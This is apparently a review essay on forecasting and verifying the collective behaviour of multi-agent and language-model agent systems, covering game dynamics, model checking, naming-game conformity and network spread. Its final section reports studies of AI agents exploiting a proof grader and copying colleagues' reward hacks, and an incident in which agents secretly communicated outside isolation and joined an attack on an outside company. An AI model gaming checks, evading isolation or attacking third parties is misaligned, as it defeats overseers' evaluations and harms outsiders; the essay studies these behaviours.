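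Galla and Farmer varied α, which determines how quickly players forget, and the correlation between the players' payoffs, from −1, where one player's gain is the other's loss, to 0, where the payoffs are unrelated. Play usually settled down when the correlation was close to −1 and players forgot quickly, and usually failed to settle when payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. In some of these unsettled games the strategies repeated in a fixed cycle, and in others they were chaotic. In the most complex cases, a move could be popular for a while before its probability fell to 10⁻⁷².

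More players make this worse, according to Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, they calculated that play settles on a single outcome only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where p is the number of players, e is about 2.718 and β measures how strongly players favour moves with higher scores. With β = 0.01, two players have to forget at least 1.6 per cent of their accumulated scores per round, ten players 4.9 per cent and 101 players 16.5 per cent. The simulations that supported this were much smaller, with at most five players, who had only four moves each. When payoffs were positively correlated and memories long, play did settle, but on one of several possible outcomes.

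Real interactions have more structure than random games, and that structure can rule out chaos. Czechowski and Piliouras (2022), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied games with any number of players in which each player has exactly two actions and a payoff that depends on the actions of at most one other player. The payoffs can otherwise take any values. They proved that play in these games may cycle but cannot become chaotic under a broad family of learning rules that includes replicator dynamics. Some supply chains and some schemes for sharing river water have this form. Chaos is possible with only two players if each has three actions.

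Designers might also look for a better learning rule. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own, like the traffic jam in Braess's puzzle. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, report that over seventy years of research have not produced a rule that always reaches an equilibrium and is also efficient to compute at each step. Rules that always reach one do exist for almost all games. One such rule moves the players straight to a chosen equilibrium, but that equilibrium has to be found first, and there is no known efficient way to do so in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every efficient rule fails in some game unless equilibria are easy to compute, but they have proved this only for certain types of rule.

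### Checking finite systems

Real software has finite memory, so in principle a computer could examine every state a group can be in, but the number of states grows quickly with the size of the group. If each agent has ten states, every additional agent multiplies the number of joint states by ten. The table below shows how long a computer would take to list them at a billion per second. The last column applies to identical agents, where it may be enough to know how many are in each state, rather than which ones.

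| Agents | Joint states | Time to list them | Combinations of counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10⁵ | 0.0001 seconds | 2,002 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10 seconds | 92,378 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | about 3,200 years | 10,015,005 |
| 40 | 10⁴⁰ | about 3 × 10²³ years | 2,054,455,634 |

A program that lists states one at a time cannot feasibly handle twenty agents, but counting how many agents are in each state reduces the same system to about ten million cases. *Symbolic model checking: 10^20 states and beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) describes a method that works even when the agents differ, using compact formulas to represent whole sets of states instead of listing them. How well this works depends on how regular the system is.

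In model checking, an engineer describes a system as a set of states and the possible moves between them, and writes the required property in a logical language. A program then determines whether the property holds in everything the system could do. The engineer doesn't need to predict which moves the system will make.

*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) uses the example of robots on a straight track with numbered positions. The environment moves the robots forward, and the robots can only halt. Each robot must halt at position 2, 3 or 4, but its sensor can be wrong by one position either way. The solution is to halt as soon as the sensor shows 3 or more. The sensor shows at most 2 at position 1, so the robot never halts too early, and at least 3 at position 4, so it never halts too late.

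Kouvaros and Lomuscio wanted to check properties that involve several robots, such as whether a robot that halts knows that all the others are in the target area. Written out in full for 100 robots, that property has 9,900 parts, one for each ordered pair of robots, and checking every possible number of robots in turn would never end. But the two researchers proved that certain systems have a cutoff, a number of agents for which a successful check guarantees the property for any larger number too.

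Cutoffs are not always available. *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) cites a 1986 proof by Apt and Kozen that checking a system for every possible number of agents is undecidable in general, even if each agent has finitely many states. Kouvaros and Lomuscio avoided this problem by requiring identical agents that act either one at a time or all together, and by excluding properties that refer to the "next" step, because such properties can be used to count agents.

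A small change in the property can also greatly change the time needed to check it. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) gives an example with identical agents that interact in pairs. An efficient method can determine whether at least one agent can end up in a given state. Determining whether exactly one agent can end up there is also possible, but in the worst case the time required grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

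Another approach is to design the agents so that a proof is possible. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) uses robots that sense only their near neighbours, and defines the desired pattern by what each robot should see around it. This allows a proof, without examining the states of the whole swarm, that the robots never collide or separate and that they eventually form the pattern.

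These successes involve simplified robots. When the model stays close to the software that runs on the actual machines, far fewer robots can be analysed. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes experiments with such models in which model checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

### Predicting statistics

The general character of collective behaviour can be predictable even when its exact course is not. Fromm's *On Engineering and Emergence* compares complex systems to the weather, which forecasters can predict fairly well for tomorrow and roughly for a season, but not for a particular day a month ahead. Galla and Farmer's chaotic games also showed a general pattern, in which the players' payoffs went through calm periods and bursts of large changes, much as prices do in financial markets.

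Statistical model checking runs a simulation many times instead of examining every state. It estimates the probability of an event or the average value of a quantity, along with the margin of error. Some tools automatically determine how many runs are needed, including MultiVeStA, which *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (2026) applies to a model of economic growth.

*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tool to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. About 320 agents from two groups lived on a grid of 20 × 20 cells. Each cell can be empty or hold a member of either group, which allows 3⁴⁰⁰, or more than 10¹⁹⁰, arrangements. An agent was "happy" if at least 70 per cent of its neighbours belonged to its own group; otherwise it moved to a random empty cell. The paper estimated the share of happy agents at each step, then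 had a language model classify the neighbours for one of the agents. This did not change the overall dynamics, but it was a mild test, since only one agent used a language model and its task was the same simple one as before.

The number of simulation runs needed depends on the precision required, not on the number of agents, although each run takes longer with more agents. Estimating a probability to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, takes at most about 9,600 independent runs. Making the estimate ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many.

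Repeated simulation can easily miss rare disasters. If a system collapses in one run out of a million, 9,600 runs have only about a 1 per cent chance of including a collapse. *Formal Modelling for Multi-Robot Systems Under Uncertainty* (2023) warns that this can make the method unsuitable where safety is critical. The estimates also apply to the real system only as far as the simulated agents behave like the real ones.

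### Proof or experiment?

Edmonds and Bryson concluded that multi-agent systems need scientific foundations more than mathematical ones. They regarded a design as only a hypothesis about how the system will behave, and one that is likely to be wrong if the system is complex. They proposed that developers publish code with testable claims about its behaviour, and record the range of conditions and number of runs for each test. Others could then repeat the tests, extend them to new conditions or try to refute the claims.

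Their case rests more on what they called "messy" systems than on the theorems. These systems have no single designer, change unpredictably and are open to outsiders, so there may be no adequate description of all the running code to check. They also objected to Wooldridge and Jennings's advice to use no more than about ten agents and limit how much they communicate. Following this advice would make systems easier to analyse, but would exclude the environments where people most need them.

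Defenders of formal methods reply that tests cover only the cases that someone tried. Clarke, McMillan and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking*, point out that simulation can miss important events because simulating every case is impractical. Fromm agreed with Edmonds and Bryson that experiments are necessary but argued that they are not enough alone. There are too many possible systems to search by trial and error, so designers still need a formal statement of what they are looking for.

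The undecidability results are no reason to prefer experiments to proof, because no finite series of tests solves the halting problem either. Proof is better for a property that must never fail, provided that the system is simple enough to model and the model is accurate. If nobody can write down an accurate model, experiments are the better choice as long as occasional failures are tolerable.

Checking agents one by one is not enough, whether by proof or by experiment. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) notes that a team of robots may behave differently from its individual members, so engineers who have verified each robot may still need another method for the team. Some researchers combine proof and experiment. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), the formal model gets its probabilities from simulations of the swarm. The model checker can examine every state in that model,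 but a behaviour that never occurred in the simulations may be missing from it.

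## What can tests of single AI agents tell us about a large group?

Experimenters can measure what a language-model agent does, even though nobody can write down the rule it follows. Without that rule, formal proofs about the agent are difficult. Experimenters describe a situation in a prompt, put the same question to the model hundreds of times and count the answers. This gives a response function, the measured probability that an agent takes an action, given what it sees others do. People are harder to measure this way because they remember earlier questions and may act differently outside the laboratory.

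With a response function, a researcher can replace every agent in a simulation with a weighted coin toss and use little compute to work out what thousands of agents would do. This has worked well in simple settings, provided that the measurement covers everything the agents respond to, but it is easy to leave something out.

### The naming game

Much of this research uses the naming game, in which pairs of players earn a reward for choosing the same word. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had populations of 24 agents play the game, with every agent in a population running on the same language model.

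At each step, the simulation pairs two agents at random, and each picks a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. The prompt contains the agent's last five encounters, including both choices, and an instruction to make the choice that will earn the most points. It does not mention a wider population, and agents earn no points for group-wide agreement.

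Each population nevertheless settled on a single name. Several names were about equally popular at first, then one quickly took over. This is a convention, a shared choice that each agent follows because the others do. Populations of three of the four models tested had a convention by round 15, while those of the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents and populations choosing among 26 letters also reached agreement.

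Some letters won much more often than others, even when single agents had no preference between them. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and they traced it in a version with only two names, Q and M. An agent running on Llama 3.1 with no history picked M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By its third encounter, it picked M 56.3 per cent of the time, averaged over the eight most likely histories.

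The difference came from two histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped, so they should have had matching effects. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next with probability 0.848. An agent that had played Q against M, and then M against Q, chose Q next with probability only 0.451. Successful encounters therefore involved M more often, which reinforced M until every agent used it. The bias was already present in the single agent, but only a test that gave the agent a history could reveal it.

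Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn established conventions by letting a population settle on one name, then introducing committed agents that always used the other. Earlier experiments with people had put the critical mass, the smallest share of committed agents that can overturn an established convention, at about 25 per cent. In the AI populations, it ranged from 2 per cent (one agent among 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the name. A name that the group tended to favour anyway was harder to dislodge, and some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents.

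### Do the models just remember the answer?

The training data of language models probably includes descriptions of games like this one. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued that the agents may just be reproducing published results. They described the rules to 14 models and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a success and how play would end. Most models classified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that play would converge on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's code trims an agent's list of names after a match, which in itself makes later matches more likely.

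Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the original study, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, and the models always answered one opponent. Against one opponent, it makes sense to keep the first name that works. But if a whole population did this, it would stay divided into camps, because different pairs succeed with different names. They added that the trimming rule is a standard part of the game and helps a pair to agree, which is not the same as getting a population to agree.

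Suppose agents choose between two names, Q and M, and every agent repeats its name after a match and switches after a mismatch, as Llama 3.1 agents nearly always did in their second encounter. When a Q-user meets an M-user, both switch, so the pair still contains one of each. The number of agents using each name therefore never changes, and an evenly divided population stays evenly divided. Agreement has to come from something else, such as how agents respond to longer histories.

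Recall also poorly explains why populations give up a working convention, whether under pressure from committed agents or spontaneously. The objection still matters, because a model that recognises a game may behave differently in a situation unlike anything in its training data. Barrie and Törnberg suggest that a convincing test would need a completely new game. For forecasting, where a response comes from matters less than whether it stays the same when conditions change.

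### Larger groups can be more predictable

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) examines how the number of agents affects the outcome. Agents chose between two words at a time and remembered their last five encounters, so each agent could have only 1,365 different histories. For each history, the researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each word. Simulated agents then used these recorded probabilities to choose their words, which allowed much larger populations than live models would. Where the researchers also ran live models, the results agreed closely.

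They tested eleven pairs of socially loaded words with four models. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where there was none. Given "her" and "his", single agents had nearly the same tendencies on all four models, but populations running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and those running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

The outcome became more predictable as the group grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won about 60 per cent of runs with 3 agents, 72 per cent with 10, 98 per cent with 100 and essentially all with 1,000. A few chance early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one, so a slight bias in how agents respond determines the winner.

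The group size at which the winner became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A test with five agents would have missed this reversal. According to a press release from City St George's, the London university where Flint and Baronchelli work, safety tests almost always examine one agent alone or a group of one fixed size.

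For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced simulation with equations that track the share of agents with each history. These equations show which forms of agreement are stable, meaning that the population returns to them after a small disturbance. They also explain why large Llama populations never settled on either "less" or "more". Agreement on either word is unstable, so the group drifts away from it.

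### Can 1,000 agents agree?

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), published on the news site ScienceAlert in August 2026, describes a different experiment. The experiment was first reported in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which the journal *Science Advances* published in 2026 under a slightly different title.

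This simulation picked one agent at a time, showed it which of two arbitrary letters each of the other agents supported, and asked which one it wanted to support. Agents had no memory, earned no reward and received no instruction to agree.

For almost every model, the same formula described the response:

Probability of choosing A = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

Here m is A's lead, the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60 per cent support A, so m = 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent chooses A with probability 0.599, which is not enough for the lead to grow. If β is 3.75, the probability is 0.818 and the lead grows quickly. A group with a majority force below 1 hovers around an even split.

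Unanimity needs a stronger force. Even when all the others support A, an agent chooses B with a probability of roughly e^(−2β), so a group of N agents will have about N × e^(−2β) dissenters on average. A group easily reaches full agreement only if this number is below one, so β must be greater than ½ ln N. With β = 2, a group of 30 has about 0.5 dissenters on average, and a group of 1,000 has about 18.

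Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force weakened as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The evidence for the largest groups is thin, since the time that 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from a single run. All ten models also date from 2023 or 2024.

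Size had the opposite effect in the naming game, where larger populations were more certain to end up with a particular word. The difference is probably because a naming-game agent considers at most five recent encounters regardless of population size, whereas the list that De Marzo's agents read gets longer with every new member.

The formula also depends on the options being meaningless. When De Marzo and colleagues named them "yes" and "no", models favoured "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted. Models may behave differently again when decisions have consequences. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that two follow-up preprints suggest the same conformity can lead models to wrong answers and unsafe values.

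### Two of ten is not twenty of a hundred

On a social network, agents see only what their own contacts do, and some have many more contacts than others. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested whether a forecast has to account for both facts.

They built networks of 1,000 agents and had a few randomly chosen "seed" agents share a post. Every other agent then decided whether to pass it on. They prompted the model to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, showed it the post, told it how many of the agent's contacts supported the post, and asked for a yes or a no. An agent that declined was asked again each time more of its contacts shared the post. Two of the four posts were about migration, one was about defunding the police and one was about the right to own a gun.

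To forecast how far each post would spread, Baumann and Starnini measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares the post when m of its k contacts have shared it. They tested 147 values of k, up to 155, and queried the model 200 times for each combination of m and k. This took about two million queries per post.

Classic theories of how behaviour spreads assume that people respond either to the fraction of their contacts who have adopted it or to the number, but these agents followed neither rule. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When the agent saw 20 of 100 contacts share it, the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The table shows the point at which sharing became more likely than not, with ranges covering the four posts.

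| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

The forecast also has to account for an agent getting another chance to share each time one of its contacts shares. If an agent would share with probability 0.1 after one contact shares, 0.2 after two and 0.3 after three, the probability that it has shared after all three chances is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.496. Baumann and Starnini combined these cumulative probabilities with the distribution of contacts in the network to calculate how far a post would spread. They also ran simulations that replaced each query to the model with a random draw from f.

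One test forecast ignored the number of contacts and averaged all the curves into a single response to the fraction of contacts who had shared the post. It failed badly on networks with hubs, agents with far more contacts than most. Only 11 per cent of agents there had ten or more contacts, but they accounted for 94 per cent of the average because it gave every number of contacts equal weight. These agents shared when only a small fraction of their contacts had, so the average agent was much readier to share than a typical one. The forecast was that a post would spread across the network from almost no seeds. With live models, reaching half of the network took 6 to 15 per cent of the agents as seeds, depending on the post.

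Averages still produced errors when they were weighted by how common each number of contacts was. A fixed correction would not work either, because the errors can go in either direction. An agent with three contacts, one of which had shared the gun post, shared it with probability 0.82, compared with at most 0.23 for the other posts. The averaged response put the probability for the gun post at 0.45. On the sparsest network, where most agents had few contacts, seeds of about 3 per cent were enough for the gun post to reach half of the live agents, and the averaged forecast did not predict this.

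Measuring agents in one large group did not help. Baumann and Starnini took the response of an agent with 155 contacts and applied it to everyone. Posts spread everywhere from the smallest seed when they treated it as a response to the fraction, but hardly spread at all when they treated it as a response to the number.

Forecasts using the full f(m, k) closely matched the live simulations, including the share of seeds at which a post took off. Baumann and Starnini say they expected this. Their agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k, so f should describe them completely. The size of the error in forecasts that leave out one variable is more informative. Two of the posts still spread slightly earlier than the full forecast predicted. On two of the three networks, the live result for the police post was closer to the averaged forecast than to the full one, which is puzzling if f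 describes the agents completely.

These results come from one small model, Mistral 7B, with one prompt, four posts and yes-or-no answers. Agents in real use may remember past dealings, have different personas, and see who shared a post and what they wrote about it, and each of these factors would have to be measured too. Memory also makes an agent's decisions depend on its earlier ones, so the calculation for repeated chances would no longer hold. Even without these factors, the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts.

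### Hubs and committed minorities

A network also determines who meets whom, which matters even if agents do not know how many contacts they have. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the stored naming-game responses from the group-size study to simulate between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on networks. They compared three sparser networks with one in which any two agents could meet.

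For three of the four models, agents agreed fastest when any agent could meet any other. On the sparsest network, where every agent had four neighbours, agreement took up to 12 times as long. The network rarely changed which word won. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 favoured the same word on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 10,000 agents who could all meet each other, "she" always beat "he", but when each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 95 per cent of the time. With 100,000 agents it won every time, so the reversal was not caused by a small population.

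Sparse networks could also make agreement possible. Llama populations of these sizes never settled on "young" or "old" when any agent could meet any other, but always did when each agent had four neighbours. Agreement disappeared again when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every encounter, so it depended on the same agents meeting repeatedly.

Passaro and colleagues then measured how many committed agents it took to overturn a convention among 10,000 agents, and how that number depended on where the committed agents were. The table gives the median critical mass across models and word pairs.

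| Position of committed agents | Network with large hubs | Network with few large hubs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

Hubs are effective because they take part in more encounters. In the network with large hubs, the best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents had 55 neighbours on average, while the least-connected half had about four. An attacker would only need to put ordinary but stubborn agents in well-connected positions, without hacking any agent or sending any harmful content.

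The results behind the medians vary widely. In 27 cases the committed agents had to make up at least 95 per cent of the population, while in 15 others the convention collapsed with no committed agents. Tests in which any agent can meet any other can also overstate how robust a convention is. For Phi-4, overturning the favoured word took 29 per cent of agents in such a population but only 13 per cent when each agent had four neighbours. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with 24 and 31 per cent. All of these agents chose between two words and followed stored probabilities, so the figures show how position matters but are not estimates for any deployed system.

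### Agents that give reasons

Agents that exchange arguments are harder to describe with a table of responses. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied about 10,000 communities, most of them with 32 agents. Each community discussed a mathematics problem or a political statement for eight rounds. Each agent had its own expertise or personality and received messages from contacts labelled as friendly or unfriendly. On mathematics, discussion changed the majority's answer from wrong to correct more often than from correct to wrong. On politics, majorities moved from the left to the right more often than the reverse.

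El and colleagues fitted a formula much like De Marzo's to the changes of opinion they observed in groups, rather than to tests of single agents. The formula had a term for each agent's own leaning and separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly contacts. Under their scoring method, a forecast that nobody would change their mind in the next round scored 50 per cent. The formula scored between 75 and 86 per cent on questions it had not been fitted to. A simpler version, with a single strength for all contacts, did little better than chance for some models. The full formula also scored 80 to 82 per cent in a community of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

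Forecasting all eight rounds from the opening opinions was harder. The formula scored between 61 and 77 per cent, compared with 53 to 65 per cent for assuming that no agent would change its opinion. It was better at predicting what share of communities would have each outcome, such as staying split or switching majorities, with an average error of 3 to 5 percentage points. But it could not reliably predict the outcome for a particular community. When El and colleagues repeated a discussion with the same agents, question and network, it often ended differently, purely because of randomness in the models' answers. This randomness did not average out with 32 agents, though it might in much larger communities, as it did in the naming game.

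## What have large groups of AI agents done without instruction?

In 2026, several large groups of agents with access to files, tools and message boards did things that nobody had asked for. They shared a way to cheat, objected to cheating and divided up work among themselves. These agents could do much more than those in the naming game, which could only pick from options that researchers gave them. The best evidence comes from experiments and one investigated incident. A public website provides far more data, but it is often unclear whether an agent or its owner was responsible for a post.

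### Cheating and protest among mathematics agents

Google DeepMind set up 100 agents to see how they would collaborate on mathematics. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened, and Clark summarised it at length in *Import AI 472*.

All the agents ran on one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They were given 71 problems, from simple ones to open conjectures, and had to write proofs in Lean for an automatic grader. They were warned in their instructions that any attempt to bypass the check would earn no credit. Agents could post on a public bulletin board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. They could also report bugs and grievances to the organisers, but nobody read these reports during the run.

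The researchers told the agents to collaborate, but the scoring made them compete. Each problem locked permanently to the first agent to submit, so any other agent still working on it had wasted its effort, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the group had correctly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then found a flaw in the grader that let worthless proofs pass. The library published prover-theta's submissions like any others, and agents looking there for good techniques found the trick. Some later passed it on in messages. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems, at about twice its earlier pace.

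Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents by how they responded:

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the rules |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and raised objections |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | Kept working on proofs and never noticed |

The 14 per cent figure understates how readily agents cheated, because most never knew they could. Of the 38 that knew, 14 (37 per cent) cheated. Some agents switched to cheating after seeing cheats enter the library without penalty and concluding that the warning was a bluff. Others switched after repeatedly losing problems to agents that cheated.

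Agents objected in several ways. Prover-beta examined the library, alerted three other agents privately, filed reports demanding disqualifications and stopped proving in protest. Prover-rho confirmed that the exploit worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Prover-phi demanded that the organisers cancel the credit given to agents that had cheated and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed repairs to the grader.

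None of this stopped the cheating. The researchers read the reports only afterwards, and agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author. Paglieri and colleagues recommend giving agents such tools, including penalties that grow with repeated offences. According to The Next Web, they also found that the channels that spread the trick let other agents expose it. That is a fair point against cutting off communication, but 100 agents took almost an hour to find the flaw once, and without the library each would have had to find it alone.

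The behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was not a fluke. But a case study like this cannot separate the effect of the library from that of the race for credit.

### Copying a colleague's shortcut

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments that changed one condition at a time. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents in teams could also open a record of their colleagues' earlier code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected.

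Seven per cent of agents broke the rule when working alone. In teams, 94 per cent broke it after seeing a colleague's cheating accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work.

This contrast probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. The records contained whatever live colleagues had submitted, so a problem that invited cheating would have put more cheats in the records and also made agents more likely to cheat regardless of what they saw. A later experiment controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw, and the effect was still very large. Seeing one instead of none raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent on the same model, gpt-5.6-luna. Cheating rose from 9 to 86 per cent on gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent on gpt-5.6-terra.

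Cheating could also start without an example. Team instructions normally included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not get the sentence.

Vaid found evidence that a colleague's accepted cheat can both act as permission to cheat and show other agents how to do it. Adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the record still showed the method, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats there cheated too.

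Warnings from honest colleagues worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, compared with 82 per cent if it was marked as accepted. This may help explain why the protests in DeepMind's group achieved so little, since the grader had already accepted the fraudulent proofs.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds, instead of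 30 per cent. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

The agents' behavior also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Vaid cautions that this ranking may not hold elsewhere, citing a study in which an earlier Claude model copied colleagues' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Every task in Vaid's experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

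Agents do not necessarily pass on what they learn. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed three agents in each team with a planted colleague that posted a message about cheating. Of the 420 agents, 332 read the message, but in 131 of the 140 teams none of the three posted anything. The study found no clear evidence that cheating spread among the three, but 11 posts provided little data. Vaid's record and DeepMind's library both published agents' work automatically, so a cheat could spread without any agent choosing to share it.

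### Organisation on an improvised message board

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity evaluation. They sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they began working together to find ways to get credit anyway. Some acted as coordinators and delegated work, which other agents divided further. Some recruited volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' own tasks. Signals such as HOLD and VETO helped agents avoid interfering with each other, though they still had conflicts. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

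The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, and relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents made errors, and the investigators expected they had not caught them all. The data also lacked a small part of the activity. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on one internal model, which the investigators could not query. It is uncertain how spontaneous the teamwork was. One researcher said training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR could not investigate this within the agreed scope.

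### Moltbook

Moltbook is a public forum, modelled on Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote. Its owners did not assign the agents a task. It opened in January 2026 and became famous within days, when agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and written manifestos against humanity. *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Hui, 2025) had already analysed 7.7 million posts by over 65,000 agents on Chirper.ai, an earlier site of the same kind.

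*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) reports that 183,565 Moltbook accounts had produced 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments by 31 July. Only a quarter of these accounts commented, compared with 41 per cent of users in a similar period of Reddit's early history. Exchanges on Moltbook were mostly one-way. Its communities resembled each other more than Reddit's did, and their content drifted away from the topics in their names.

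Other measurements found more similarity to human forums. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that activity was very unevenly distributed and that attention to posts faded much as it does on human forums. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded to social rewards, converged on the norms of their communities and enforced them.

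These patterns would reveal little about agents if people directed most of the posts. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, reported that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents and that people could post while posing as agents.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by timing. Many agents wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to check the site, whereas a person may prompt one at any moment. Li therefore measured how irregular each account's posting was:

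Coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in two weeks, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral themes, including the religion and claims of consciousness, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous account. One of them, agents' talk of "my human", echoed the platform's instructions.

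*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting indicates automation but argues that irregular posting does not prove a person was involved. An agent may react to a mention, lose its connection or decide not to post. A simple calculation supports this argument. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, the gaps between its posts have a coefficient of variation of √(1 − p). This exceeds 0.5 whenever p is below 0.75, even if nobody prompts the agent.

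A long interruption, such as Moltbook's 44-hour outage during Li's two weeks, has a larger effect. Unless the calculation leaves out that gap, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours would score slightly above 1 and count as human-influenced.

Li treats the shutdown as the main confirmation of the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. But Li also explains a surge of regular posting after the restart by saying that those agents needed no manual reconfiguration, which conflicts with the first explanation.

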